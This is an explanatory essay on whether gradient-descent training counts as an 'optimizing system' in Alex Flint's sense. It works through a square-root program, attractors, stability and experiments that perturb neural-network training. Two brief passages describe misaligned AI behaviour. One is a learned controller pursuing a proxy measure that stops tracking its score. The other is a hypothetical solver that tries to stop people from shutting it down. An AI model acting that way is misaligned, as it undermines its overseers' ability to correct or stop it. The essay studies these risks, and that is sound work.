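# Are training algorithms optimizing systems? Robustness, targets and the location of optimization in machine learning

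## What is an optimizing system, and what is a training algorithm?

To train a machine learning model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it makes smaller errors on a set of examples. Almost every modern neural network, from image classifiers to large language models, is trained with some version of gradient descent. Mathematicians class gradient descent as an optimization algorithm, a method for finding the inputs that make a function as small (or as large) as possible.

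Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI use the word "optimization" more broadly than mathematicians do. They apply it to anything that keeps moving part of the world towards a particular outcome despite interference, such as a team building a house. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines this broader idea in terms of physical systems and calls whatever meets the definition an optimizing system. Whether a training run is an optimizing system in this sense depends on which outcome it tends towards and what happens when someone disturbs it halfway, so the mathematical label does not settle the question.

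Daniel Filan (2018) argued in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a clear definition of an optimizer would be useful in practice, because programmers may write code that contains one without noticing. Suppose an engineer trains a controller, a network that takes in observations and returns actions, to earn a high score in some environment. The controller might itself be an optimizer, choosing actions by some other measure that has so far risen and fallen with the score. In a new environment, that measure might stop tracking the score, and the controller could cause outcomes nobody wanted. An engineer with a good definition could check whether the controller contains an optimizer before releasing it.

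### How training works

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Large language models have billions of them, but one is enough to show the method. Take a model that multiplies its input by a single parameter *w*, and give it two training examples: for input 1 the right output is 2, and for input 2 the right output is 6. No value of *w* fits both, since the first example needs *w* = 2 and the second needs *w* = 3. The loss is the number that sums up how badly the model does. Here it can be the average of the squared errors:

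L(*w*) = ½ [(*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 6)²]

At *w* = 0 the loss is 20. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. In this example it works out as 5*w* − 14. Gradient descent moves the parameter the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

At a starting value of *w* = 0, the gradient is −14, so a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 1.4. The gradient there is −7, so *w* moves to 2.1, and the next update takes it to 2.45. Each update halves the remaining distance to 2.8, where the gradient is zero and the loss is at its minimum of 0.4. A model with a billion parameters follows the same formula, but its gradient is a list of a billion slopes, one for each parameter. The loss of a neural network can also have many valleys, ridges and flat stretches, while the loss in this example has a single valley.

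Computing the full gradient at every step is impractical for a real dataset, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples, drawing a new batch each time. Suppose each batch in the example above holds one of the two examples. At *w* = 2.8 the full gradient is zero, but the first example moves *w* down to 2.64 and the second moves it up to 2.96. These moves cancel on average, but each one shifts *w*, so it never settles at 2.8. It wanders between 2 and 3, and a smaller step size keeps it nearer to 2.8 most of the time. This is one reason practitioners usually lower the step size as a run goes on.

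The formula is only the update rule. Popular variants add to it, for example by keeping a running average of past gradients and moving along that average. The training algorithm consists of the update rule and the loop that applies it thousands or millions of times. The training process also includes the model's architecture and random starting parameters, the loss, the data and their order, the step-size schedule, the stopping rule, and the hardware. It often includes engineers, who watch the loss and restart the run from a saved copy when something goes wrong. The process can therefore have properties that the algorithm lacks. For example, a run can survive a power cut if someone reloads a saved copy, but nothing in the update formula contributes to this.

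### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of its possible configurations, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. The system must also keep tending toward the same target set when something perturbs it on the way.

Flint illustrates an optimizing system with a closed chamber in which a building crew has food, beds, materials, a blueprint and a reason to follow it. Left alone, the contents of the chamber turn into a house that matches the blueprint. If an intruder takes down some walls at night, the crew rebuilds them the next day. But an intruder who scrambled the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough would leave no crew to rebuild anything. Every basin has a limit of this kind, and a system pushed past it no longer tends towards its old target.

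A ball in a valley also qualifies, but only just. Its target set is the bottom of the valley, or several low points if the floor is uneven, and its basin is the whole valley. If someone pushes the ball sideways or uphill, it still ends up at the bottom, but if someone turns it into a cube, it stays where it is.

A tree does much better. Flint takes a sealed block of air and soil, 100 metres on each side, with one living tree in it. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. There are many of these, since the branches could divide in countless ways, but they are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the same atoms. The basin runs from a seed in the ground to a nearly full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes which member of the target set the tree will reach, but the tree keeps growing. Even a tree cut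 off at the base can sprout a new trunk.

A satellite in orbit fails the test, because a push puts it into a different orbit and nothing brings it back. On Flint's account, billiard balls in motion fail too, because if someone moves one ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest in a different arrangement. This is true of the balls' positions but not their speeds, since friction stops every ball whatever its initial speed and however often someone nudges it, and the configurations in which all speeds are zero are a tiny part of all those possible. Whether something is an optimizing system therefore depends on what counts as a configuration and which target set is in question. Claims about training need to specify both too, since a run may tend reliably towards a low loss without tending towards any particular parameters.

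Filan's bottle cap is a counterexample to several older definitions of optimization. These said, roughly, that a system optimizes for something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. A cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, so by these definitions the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. Filan thought this was plainly wrong, because the cap is a rigid object that some designer shaped for a purpose. He also objected that the definitions would make his liver an optimizer of his bank balance. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he argued that they also miss some real optimizers. The title refers to thought experiments in which a standby mechanism would have brought about the same result anyway.

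Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap without referring to designers. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target set, and nothing moves from the basin into the target set. If a water molecule gets out, the cap doesn't bring it back.

The definition admits some odd cases. *A new definition of optimizer* objects that a toaster would pass a robustness test of this kind, since the bread ends up toasted or burnt however one rearranges it inside. A rocket set to burn all its fuel would also pass, with "no fuel left" as its target. One response is to accept such cases but give them little weight. *Defining optimization* does this with very simple systems and reserves the word "agents" for the more interesting class. *Draft introduction to optimization* likewise treats optimization as the broader notion, which includes balls rolling into basins,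 and agency as a special case. If such cases count, calling something an optimizing system conveys little information, and it is more informative to describe how strongly and in what way the system meets the definition.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint offers three measures for this, and one example illustrates all three. In it, a robot beside the ball in the valley has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom.

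A system's robustness is how many kinds of perturbation it can undergo, and how large they can be, without changing where it ends up. Adding a capable robot to a ball rolling down a slope makes the system much more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it for good. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, with the ball alone near the bottom of the scale and the ball with its robot much higher.

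The robot also introduces new weaknesses. Almost no microscopic change to a ball and a valley will stop the ball from reaching the bottom, but one flipped bit in the robot's memory may disable the robot. This pattern is typical of a system with high duality, which divides cleanly into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it acts on, unlike a tree, which has almost no duality. A high-duality system tends to tolerate changes to the part acted on, here the ball, and break under changes to the part that optimizes, here the robot.

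Some small changes to the robot's memory give it a new target. Reversing a sign in the right calculation makes the robot carry the ball to the highest point it can find, and it overcomes obstacles as well as before. Retargetability means that a tiny change can give a system a new target set and leave it an optimizing system. A rolling ball lacks this property, because no comparably tiny change will make it roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean rewriting the DNA in all its cells at once.

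Flint describes the measures but gives no formula for any of them. The number of ways to perturb a system depends on how one counts them, and a microscopic change to a robot's memory can matter more than a boulder in its path. The measures work best for comparing systems described in the same terms.

### Why the unit is the whole system

Flint treats the part that acts and the part it acts on as one physical system, because the two often cannot be separated. The definition therefore does not start with an optimizer and then describe its effect on its surroundings. Flint compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In the sealed block with the tree, natural selection explains how such a tree came to exist, but it is not a part of the block. The tree's DNA seems a better candidate for the optimizer, since it stays the same as the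 tree grows and damage to it can be fatal. But DNA builds nothing without the machinery of the cell, and the cell needs water and energy from the rest of the tree.

His second reason, which applies directly to computers, is that a complete physical system contains the causes of its own changes. Someone who studies only the part that changes, such as a list of parameters, is studying something inert and leaves out what changes it. The approach owes much to *Embedded Agency*, in which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the puzzles that arise from imagining an agent as separate from the world it acts on.

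No closed system can keep optimizing forever, because it eventually runs out of power, its contents decay, and it drifts towards uniform disorder. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the system's tendency towards its target to hold only up to some time *T*. A training run needs both conditions, since it draws electricity from outside and lasts for a finite number of steps.

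### The earlier idea: improbable outcomes

Flint contrasted his definition with Eliezer Yudkowsky's. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) described optimization as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. For example, a car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them makes a vehicle that runs. His measure ranks all possible outcomes by the preferences of whatever produced the result, then calculates the share that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. A smaller share means more optimization. A companion essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), expressed this measure in bits.

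This measure applies to a finished outcome and requires a preference ordering. Flint's definition requires neither, because it concerns what the system would do from other starting points and after other disturbances, which an investigator can test by interfering with the system. Someone who finds a car in a desert can apply Yudkowsky's measure by guessing what its makers wanted, but can't learn from the car whether the factory would have recovered from a broken conveyor belt.

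Yudkowsky's and Flint's accounts are closer than that contrast suggests. Yudkowsky also wrote that it is useful to describe a system as optimizing when people who can perturb it can no longer predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. This is nearly the same as robustness, except that it depends on what the observer can predict. If a plain mechanical description predicts just as well, Yudkowsky would drop the talk of optimization, so he would not say that a coin that always lands heads "wants" to land heads. By that rule, the ball in the valley would not be described as optimizing, while Flint counts it as a weak case.

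The choice of definition matters for training algorithms. Filan pointed out that a definition based on what an observer can predict fails for someone who has the source code and can calculate everything the program will do. Engineers are in that position with gradient descent, since they could in principle work out every step by hand. Filan still counted gradient ascent (the same method run uphill) as optimization, because the algorithm shows that each iteration improves its objective a little. Flint's definition also works when the code is fully known, because whether a system recovers from a disturbance doesn't depend on the observer. But Filan wanted to recognize optimization without running the program, and to find out whether a system is robust, one normally has to run it and interfere with it, or prove a theorem about it.

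### Attractors

Such theorems come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time under a fixed rule. In that theory, the nearest counterpart to a target set is an attractor. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) defines the basin of attraction of a set A as the starting points from which the system eventually comes within any given distance of A, however small, and stays within it. For A to be an attracting set, the rule must also map A onto itself, and states that begin close to A must remain close. Definitions vary, and Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful one and proposed another, based on where orbits probably end up in the long run.

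An idealized form of gradient descent is a standard example. In a gradient system, the state moves continuously down the steepest slope of some function V. Rauch's *Gradient Systems* shows that V then falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it keeps falling until the state reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point is an attractor if the surface curves upwards in every direction there. Its basin, the set of starting states that lead to it, includes at least the lake formed by filling the valley with water to any level below the lowest pass, as long as the minimum is the only stationary point in the lake. The gradient is also zero at the pass, but a state slightly to one side slides away. Some minima are not attractors. Rauch gives a contrived example in which smaller and smaller rings of stationary points surround the minimum, and a state that starts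 on a ring stays there.

Gradient descent on a computer moves in discrete steps instead of along a continuous path, and stochastic gradient descent adds noise to those steps, so these results carry over only with extra conditions.

Flint says his concept is very close to that of a system with attractors, but he also requires a small target set. The universe drifts towards maximum disorder, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to that state. The target set therefore almost fills the basin, so he counts the universe as at best an extremely weak optimizing system. He also lists a satellite in orbit as a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into, which conflicts with his earlier, correct argument that a satellite has no target set. As MathWorld's *Attractor* explains, conservative systems, those that lose no energy, have no attractors.

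The words "despite perturbations" in Flint's essay cover both changes to a system's state and changes to the rule by which that state moves. A reviewer objected that the words add nothing, since a system that is still in its basin after a push will reach the target by the definition of a basin. This is correct for a single push if the description of the state includes everything one could push, but in practice it rarely does. If a physicist describes the ball by its position and speed, turning it into a cube changes the law of motion but not the state as described. Similarly, if the parameters are the state in training, overwriting some of them is a move within the basin or out of it, while corrupting the data or the code changes the rule by which the parameters move. Someone who studied only the loss surface would miss this second kind of interference.

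### Two senses of "optimizer"

In machine learning, "optimizer" is a common technical term. The documentation of TensorFlow, a widely used software library, defines an optimizer as something that "adjusts variables to minimize some specified value". *Optimizers*, a page from the documentation of another library, fastai, describes an object that, each time a program calls it, only applies one step to each parameter that has a gradient. This object is an update rule written as code, and it can't reach a minimum on its own because something else has to supply the gradients and call it repeatedly.

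In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they could work, an optimizer is something that pushes its surroundings towards an outcome. Joar Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, made a closely related distinction between a system that solves a computational optimization problem and a system that optimizes its environment. A program that solves linear programs (planning problems with linear constraints) is an optimizer only in the computational sense. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that looks up its next move in a table of learned values comes to push its environment in a consistent direction without running an optimization algorithm internally, so it fits only the second sense.

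*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses a narrower definition. It counts a system as an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system" (as quoted in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*). A tree meets Flint's definition but does not obviously meet this one.

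Skalse lists gradient descent as an example of an optimizer in his computational sense, but this does not imply that it optimizes its environment. He compares a computer that solves very large linear programs at high speed with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The first may well be the better solver, even though it does nothing to prevent a shutdown.

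## Does gradient descent on a one-variable problem meet the definition?

The first example of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* is an eight-line Python program that finds the square root of 2. It runs gradient descent on the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² equals 2 and positive everywhere else. The slope of this function is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). The program starts at *x* = 1 and uses a step size of 0.001, so each pass through its loop computes

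new *x* = *x* − 0.004 · *x* · (*x*² − 2)

The loop ends when the size of the slope falls below 10⁻⁸.

Starting from 1, the program moves *x* to 1.004, then to 1.008, and reaches 1.387 after 200 updates. Suppose someone pauses it there with a debugger (a tool for inspecting and changing running code) and replaces 1.387 with 5. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next update moves *x* to 4.54. The next two give 4.20 and 3.94, and after about 260 updates *x* is within 0.01 of √2. Nothing in the code detects the change, but the slope depends only on the current value of *x*, so the program continues as if it had started at 5. Most code does not recover like this. As Flint notes, overwriting a variable while a web server is using it will probably crash the server or make it return a wrong answer.

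Near √2, the slope is about 16 times the distance to √2, so with a step size of 0.001 the program removes about 1.6% of the remaining error with each update and halves it in about 43 updates. An undisturbed run starting from 1 ends after roughly 1,300 updates, and the run with the overwrite ends about 200 updates later.

Flint adds that, given time to converge fully, the disturbed run will give the same answer down to the last bit. This isn't quite true of the program as written, which stops once *x* is within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2. The undisturbed run stops just below √2 and the disturbed run just above, so their answers agree to nine digits and differ in the tenth. Without the stopping rule, the two runs would still stall about 10⁻¹⁴ apart, where the corrections become too small to change the stored number. The program's target is therefore a very short range of numbers around √2.

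### Which starting numbers work

Flint writes that the initial estimate "can be any number whatsoever", and he takes the starting configurations to be all the numbers that the computer can represent. The arithmetic doesn't bear this out. The update can also be written as

new *x* = *x* · (1.008 − 0.004*x*²)

When *x* is between 0 and √252 (about 15.87), the bracket is positive, so *x* stays positive. From any start in this range, the first update brings *x* below 6.2, and *x* then moves towards √2 without crossing it. Above 15.87 the bracket is negative, so *x* jumps to the other side of zero. At √502 (about 22.41) the bracket equals −1, so each update only reverses the sign of *x*. If *x* starts beyond that, each update leaves it farther from zero.

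| Starting *x* | Next two values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | stays at 0 |
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008 | −√2 |
| 16 | −0.256, −0.258 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
| 21 | −15.88, 0.003 | √2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46 | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5 | grows without limit |

For starting points between 15.87 and 22.41, the outcome depends on how many times *x* jumps across zero. Starting points up to about 21.00 cross once and end at −√2, while those from there to about 22.12 cross twice and end at √2. The bands keep alternating up to 22.41, each about a fifth as wide as the one before. A few isolated starting points, such as √252, land exactly on 0.

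Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analysed the same function in rescaled form. His formula for the outer limit gives 22.41 for this program, and he also notes that the sign of the starting point doesn't separate the two basins. With more than one parameter, the boundary of the convergence region can be fractal, as *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes in one problem. Near that boundary, with a step size close to the critical value, nobody can usefully predict how sharply the loss will curve at the minimum the run reaches.

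Starting from 23, gradient descent diverges. After seven updates *x* is about −4 × 10⁹⁴, and Python stops with an error because the next calculation produces a number too large to store. The slope of (*x*² − 2)² grows roughly as the cube of *x*, so any fixed step size is too large for a distant enough start. Cutting the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 only raises the threshold for divergence from 22.4 to 70.7. Guarantees of convergence from every start therefore usually assume a limit on how fast the slope can change, and *On Persistently Resetting Learning Integrators* (2025) calls this assumption indispensable. Convexity (having a single bowl shape) isn't enough to guarantee convergence either. The function *x*⁴ is convex, but with a step size of 0.001 gradient descent on it diverges from any start beyond about 22.4. This contradicts Flint's claim, made in a separate example, that gradient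 descent on convex functions will certainly reach the minimum.

The stopping rule causes a different failure. Near zero, the magnitude of the slope is about 8 times that of *x*, so a start within 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of zero ends the loop at once with the wrong answer. This matters if the claim about every representable number is meant literally. In the standard 64-bit format, nearly half of all numbers are that close to zero, and about half are larger in magnitude than 22.4. Fewer than 2% lead to either root, and fewer than 1% lead to √2. These proportions reflect how computers store numbers more than how people use the program, since an ordinary starting guess such as 1 or 10 gives the right answer.

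### Choosing the target set

If the target set contains only √2, the basin consists of the positive numbers up to 15.87, except those tiny ones, plus some narrow bands farther out on both sides of zero. Replacing *x* with −1 mid-run then takes the system out of its basin.

If the target set contains both √2 and −√2, the basin is nearly every number between −22.41 and 22.41. Replacing *x* with −1 now only changes which root the program reaches. This choice of target set fits the function being minimized, which is zero at both roots, but someone who asked for the square root of 2 wanted the positive one. The larger target set makes the program look more robust partly because an unwanted answer counts as a success.

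One could also add 0 and describe the target as any point where the slope is zero. That would remove the exceptions inside the basin, but it would also count a local peak of (*x*² − 2)² as a success. A run that starts exactly at 0 stays there. If a run starts near 0, but far enough away for the loop to run at all, its distance from 0 grows by about 0.8% per update.

With either of the first two target sets, the program meets Flint's definition because it goes from a wide range of values to a very narrow one, and still reaches that narrow range after many overwrites. But the definition doesn't specify which target set to use, and whether the program counts as recovering from a given overwrite can depend on that choice.

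### Robustness, duality and retargetability in the program

On each pass, the loop recalculates the function's slope and value, then adjusts *x*. It uses the step size and the constants in the formula but never changes them. This difference explains most of the program's strengths and weaknesses.

An error in *x* shrinks over the following updates. An error in the slope causes one bad step, because the next pass recalculates the slope. Overwriting the value of the function has no effect, because the program computes (*x*² − 2)² on every pass but never uses it. But an error in the step size remains and affects every later update.

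When started near √2, the program still converges with any positive step size below 0.125, which is 125 times the original, although the basin shrinks as the step size grows. At 0.1, the basin's outer edge is at 2.65, compared with 22.41 at the original step size. At 0.15, *x* ends up alternating between about 1.03 and 1.61 instead of settling. Hofmann describes how, at still larger values, this cycle of two numbers gives way to cycles of four, eight and so on, and then to chaos. In Flint's program, chaos first appears at a step size of about 0.163, and above 0.25 almost every start escapes. With a step size of 0.3, *x* goes from 1 to 2.2, then to −5.3, then to 160. *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) had already sorted the behaviour of the same kind of map into five phases, including periodic and chaotic ones.

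The program therefore has high duality, like the robot that moves a ball. The number *x* is the part acted on, and the code, constants and step size belong to the part that acts. Changes to *x* are mostly harmless, while a lasting change to the other part can stop the program from working.

The program is also easy to retarget. Changing the constant 2 to 3 in the line that calculates the slope makes it find √3 instead. In binary, 2 and 3 differ by a single bit. The same change in the line that calculates the function's value has no effect on the result, because the program never uses that value. With a step size of 0.001, however, the program can find square roots only of numbers below 250. With 300 in place of 2, it alternates between about 12.7 and 19.7 instead of settling at the correct answer of about 17.3.

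Reversing the sign of the update makes *x* climb the function. Starting points between −√2 and √2 now lead to the peak at 0, and those beyond ±√2 diverge because the function has no highest point. Flint's robot worked just as well after the sign in its memory changed, but here the basin shrinks from 22.41 on either side of zero to 1.41. So a tiny change can leave the program an optimizing system but make it less robust.

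### Why describe the whole computer?

Flint describes a configuration as a physical arrangement of the computer's atoms. He advises against the simpler approach of treating the value of *x* as the configuration and leaving out the machine, even for a purely computational process. The target set contains the arrangements in which the relevant memory cells hold the answer, or the closest number the computer can store. The basin contains every arrangement in which a working computer is running the program.

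His reason is that *x* cannot change by itself and needs a processor, code and a power supply to change it. If the system includes these parts, the test also covers changing the step size or unplugging the computer, and the program looks much more fragile. It can recover from changes to its current estimate, but not from most changes to the rest of the computer. Flint himself claims robustness only for the variable that holds the estimate.

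The physical description also shows that changes to *x* are not all equally safe. In the standard format, the computer stores *x* in 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the scale of the number and 52 for its digits. Suppose a hardware fault flips one of these bits late in a run, when *x* is already close to √2:

- Flipping any of the 52 digit bits, or any of the five lowest scale bits, leaves a positive number from which the program returns to √2.
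- Flipping the sign bit sends it to −√2.
- Flipping any of the next five scale bits makes *x* so small that the loop ends at once with an answer close to zero.
- Flipping the highest scale bit turns *x* into a code that means "not a number". The slope then has no numerical value either, so it never falls below the threshold, and the loop runs forever.

The program recovers from 57 of the 64 possible flips. This counts only faults in the one place where the program is robust.

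### What happens once the loop stops?

When the loop ends, the answer stays in memory, but nothing maintains it. If someone changes it to 5, it stays 5. The halted computer resembles the capped bottle in this respect. Every value of *x* is now a fixed point, and none of them attracts the others.

Flint's refinement, that a system need only tend towards its target up to some time *T*, covers this case, but the choice of *T* matters. If *T* is a fixed number of updates, an overwrite just before the end leaves too little time to recover. The square-root program avoids this problem because it stops when the slope is small rather than after a set number of steps, so a late overwrite usually makes it run longer. It cannot correct an overwrite that happens just after it stops.

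Without the stopping rule, the loop would keep correcting *x* for as long as the computer had power, and the program would remain an optimizing system the whole time. The original version finds almost the same number but is an optimizing system only while it runs. A solver that calculated the answer in a single step would never be an optimizing system, which raises further problems for the definition.

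### Is the clause about perturbations redundant?

A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thought the words "despite perturbations" added nothing. That objection fails when we overwrite the step size, because doing so changes the rule by which *x* moves. The objection also has problems when we perturb only *x*.

The basin determines what happens after a single push only because nothing disturbs the system afterwards, so it does not determine what happens if the pushes continue.

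Suppose the program has reached √2 and its stopping rule has been removed. If someone subtracts any amount up to about 1.41 from *x* once, the program will bring *x* back to √2. But if they subtract just 0.0044 after every update, *x* falls below zero and settles near −1.63. Between 0 and √2, the program never raises *x* by more than about 0.00435 in one update, so it can't offset that subtraction. Smaller repeated subtractions move the resting point but keep *x* above zero. If someone subtracts 0.004 every time, *x* settles at exactly 1, and if they subtract 0.0001, it settles at about 1.408.

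The timing of larger pushes also matters. If someone subtracts 1 from *x* every 300 updates, *x* has time to recover between pushes, however many there are. If they do it every 250 updates, *x* recovers a little less each time and falls below zero after a few pushes.

The reviewer could reply that one of those pushes did take *x* out of the basin, so the original argument still stands. That is true of this program, although we can't tell from the basin alone which sequences of pushes will do it. The reply fails for log(*z*² + 1), an example from Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on this function reaches its minimum at 0 from every starting point, so the basin is the whole number line and no push can take *z* out of it. But far from 0 the slope is roughly 2/*z*,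 which shrinks as *z* grows. If the slope has an error of 0.1 pointing outwards at every update, the error is larger than the slope itself once *z* is beyond about 20. From there *z* keeps moving away from 0 and never returns, even though it is still in the basin. A smaller error has the same effect from farther out.

### Input-to-state stability

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, has a concept for the kind of robustness that a basin leaves out. A system has input-to-state stability if its distance from the target obeys a bound of this form:

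distance after *k* steps ≤ β(starting distance, *k*) + γ(largest disturbance)

The first term, β, shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The second, γ, depends on the size of the disturbances and is zero if there are none. The bound therefore guarantees that the system converges to its target when there are no disturbances, and otherwise ends up within some distance of it, which is smaller for smaller disturbances. Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, calls this "graceful degradation". His examples of gradient disturbances include attacks, simulations stopped too early, and estimates from limited data.

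Cui and colleagues proved that gradient descent has a version of this property when an error enters the slope at every update. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The loss must rise without limit towards the edges of the region in which the search takes place.
- The slope must not change too abruptly at any given level of loss, and the step size must be small enough to match.
- The slope must be at least as large as some increasing function α of the gap between the current loss and its minimum. This rules out flat places anywhere except at the minimum.

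If the largest error *e* is less than half the upper limit of α, the run approaches a region where the loss is at most α⁻¹(2*e*) above its minimum, where α⁻¹(2*e*) is the gap at which α equals 2*e*. If α has no upper limit, the result covers bounded errors of any size.

For log(*z*² + 1), the third condition fails because the slope shrinks as the loss grows. Cui and colleagues show only that this case has a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability. As Sontag explains, the bound under this property depends on the accumulated effect of the disturbances rather than on the largest one. It can therefore be useful for a burst of errors that dies away, but not for an error that never stops.

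The square-root program also fails the third condition, because its slope is zero at *x* = 0, where the function's value is 4. A local version of the idea fits the program better. *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (2026) gives a local result for algorithms with a mathematical certificate of stability near a fixed point. The bound holds within some distance of the fixed point and for disturbances up to some size.

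We can calculate such a range directly for the square-root program. If someone adds or subtracts up to 0.004 after every update, always in the direction that does the most damage, *x* still ends up between 1 and about 1.62 from any start between 1 and 15. The range narrows toward √2 as the disturbances get smaller, and the guarantee no longer holds once they exceed about 0.00435. Anyone who claims that the program is robust to persistent disturbance therefore has to state how large the disturbances are and how close to √2 counts as reaching the target. The same applies to training a neural network with stochastic gradient descent, where each random batch adds a new error to the gradient.

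## Does training a neural network recover when it is disturbed?

We can work out by arithmetic how the square-root program responds when its one number is overwritten, but with a neural network, researchers have to disturb real training runs. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disturbed the training of language models and of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward. They call a run stable if its performance returns to its earlier level within a limited time after the disturbance, and collapsing if its performance keeps getting worse or never returns. By this test, the same brief jump in the step size made runs collapse with one training algorithm, while runs with two others remained stable.

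Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, set a stricter test. They trained pairs of identical image classifiers, changing as little as one parameter in one of each pair at the start of training. The two classifiers performed about equally well, so by the first test the disturbance did no harm. But they ended up with different parameters, separated by a region of high loss. Whether training recovers therefore depends on whether it must return to the same performance or to the same region of parameters.

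### What could a run return to?

After a disturbance, training can bring the loss back to zero without arriving at the same parameters. Consider a model that computes *a*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂ from two inputs and has one training example, with inputs 1 and 1 and correct output 2. The loss is (*a* + *b* − 2)², which is zero whenever *a* and *b* add up to 2. Gradient descent always changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, so from *a* = *b* = 0 it reaches *a* = *b* = 1. If someone adds 1 to *a* during the run, the loss still falls to zero, but the run ends at *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5. For the new inputs 1 and 0, the undisturbed model outputs 1 and the disturbed one outputs 1.5.

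This run recovers its low loss but not its parameters or its behaviour on new inputs. In a neural network, behaviour can also stay the same while the parameters change. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the network's output for any input.

So a training run has at least three candidate target sets:

- one particular setting of the parameters
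- every setting with a low loss
- every setting that behaves the same way on new inputs

A training run that returns to the same parameters after a disturbance also recovers its earlier loss and behaviour, but a run may return to a low loss without recovering its earlier parameters or behaviour.

### Changing the weights

Most of a network's parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. To isolate the effect of changing them, Kwok and colleagues removed every source of randomness from training. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, on the same images in the same order, and without a disturbance the copies finished identical. They then added noise to one copy's weights at a chosen point in training and trained both to the end.

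They compared the finished networks by mixing their parameters in different proportions, at 11 evenly spaced points from all of one network to all of the other. If the loss stays low all the way along this straight line, the two networks probably lie in the same valley of the loss surface. If it rises in between, the height of the rise is the loss barrier. (Kwok and colleagues call such a valley a "basin", but it is a region of low loss, while a basin of attraction is a set of starting points.)

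The main test used ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Noise at 0.01% of the scale of the starting weights produced a large barrier when added at the very start of training, even if it changed only one weight. The same noise had much less effect when added 0.5% of the way through, after about 125 of 25,000 steps. By the halfway point, only very large noise, at 10% of the starting scale, produced any barrier.

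The set of starting points that lead to a particular valley is therefore extremely narrow around an untrained network, and it widens quickly once training begins. Kwok and colleagues found no way to remove the early sensitivity. A wider and shallower network helped, as did a longer warm-up (an initial period when the step size rises gradually), but a barrier remained even with both. However, unlike in textbook chaos (the "butterfly effect"), the distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially.

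The two networks differ in more than the order of their units, because their internal responses to the same images differed in ways that reordering cannot explain. Kwok and colleagues also searched for a reordering that would line the networks up, but the one they found didn't lower the barrier. A better search might succeed. The loss and accuracy hardly changed, and test accuracy was between 88% and 90% across all the training settings they used for this task.

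Networks that have already been trained for a long time are usually much harder to divert when someone trains them further on a new task, but there are exceptions. Kwok and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most training had the largest barriers. They saw a similar trend in OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters.

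Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to weights between 20% and 40% of the way through training. They measured how many steps a run took to return to its earlier performance, and found no delay for weight noise. Passing this test doesn't show full recovery, because a run that was still improving can regain its earlier level but finish behind an undisturbed run. Kwok and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the disturbed run with an otherwise identical undisturbed one.

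The two papers seem to disagree about timing, but they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues asked whether performance recovers after a disturbance. They report that runs often recovered from disturbances in the first 30% of training, while disturbances in the last 30% frequently caused permanent collapse. A run disturbed late has little time left to recover, and their language-model runs also lower the step size during training, which slows late recovery further. They don't give figures by timing, so it is hard to say how much of the effect this explains. In the ResNet experiments, Kwok and colleagues asked whether two runs end in the same valley. Late disturbances had the least effect there because they had little time to push the runs apart.

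### Changing the order of the data

Kwok and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier study of a disturbance that nearly every training run undergoes. Stochastic gradient descent shows the network its examples in random order, often with random changes such as flipping an image. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order and different image changes. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two copies' final weights. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line, they counted the original network as stable and said the two copies had "linear mode connectivity".

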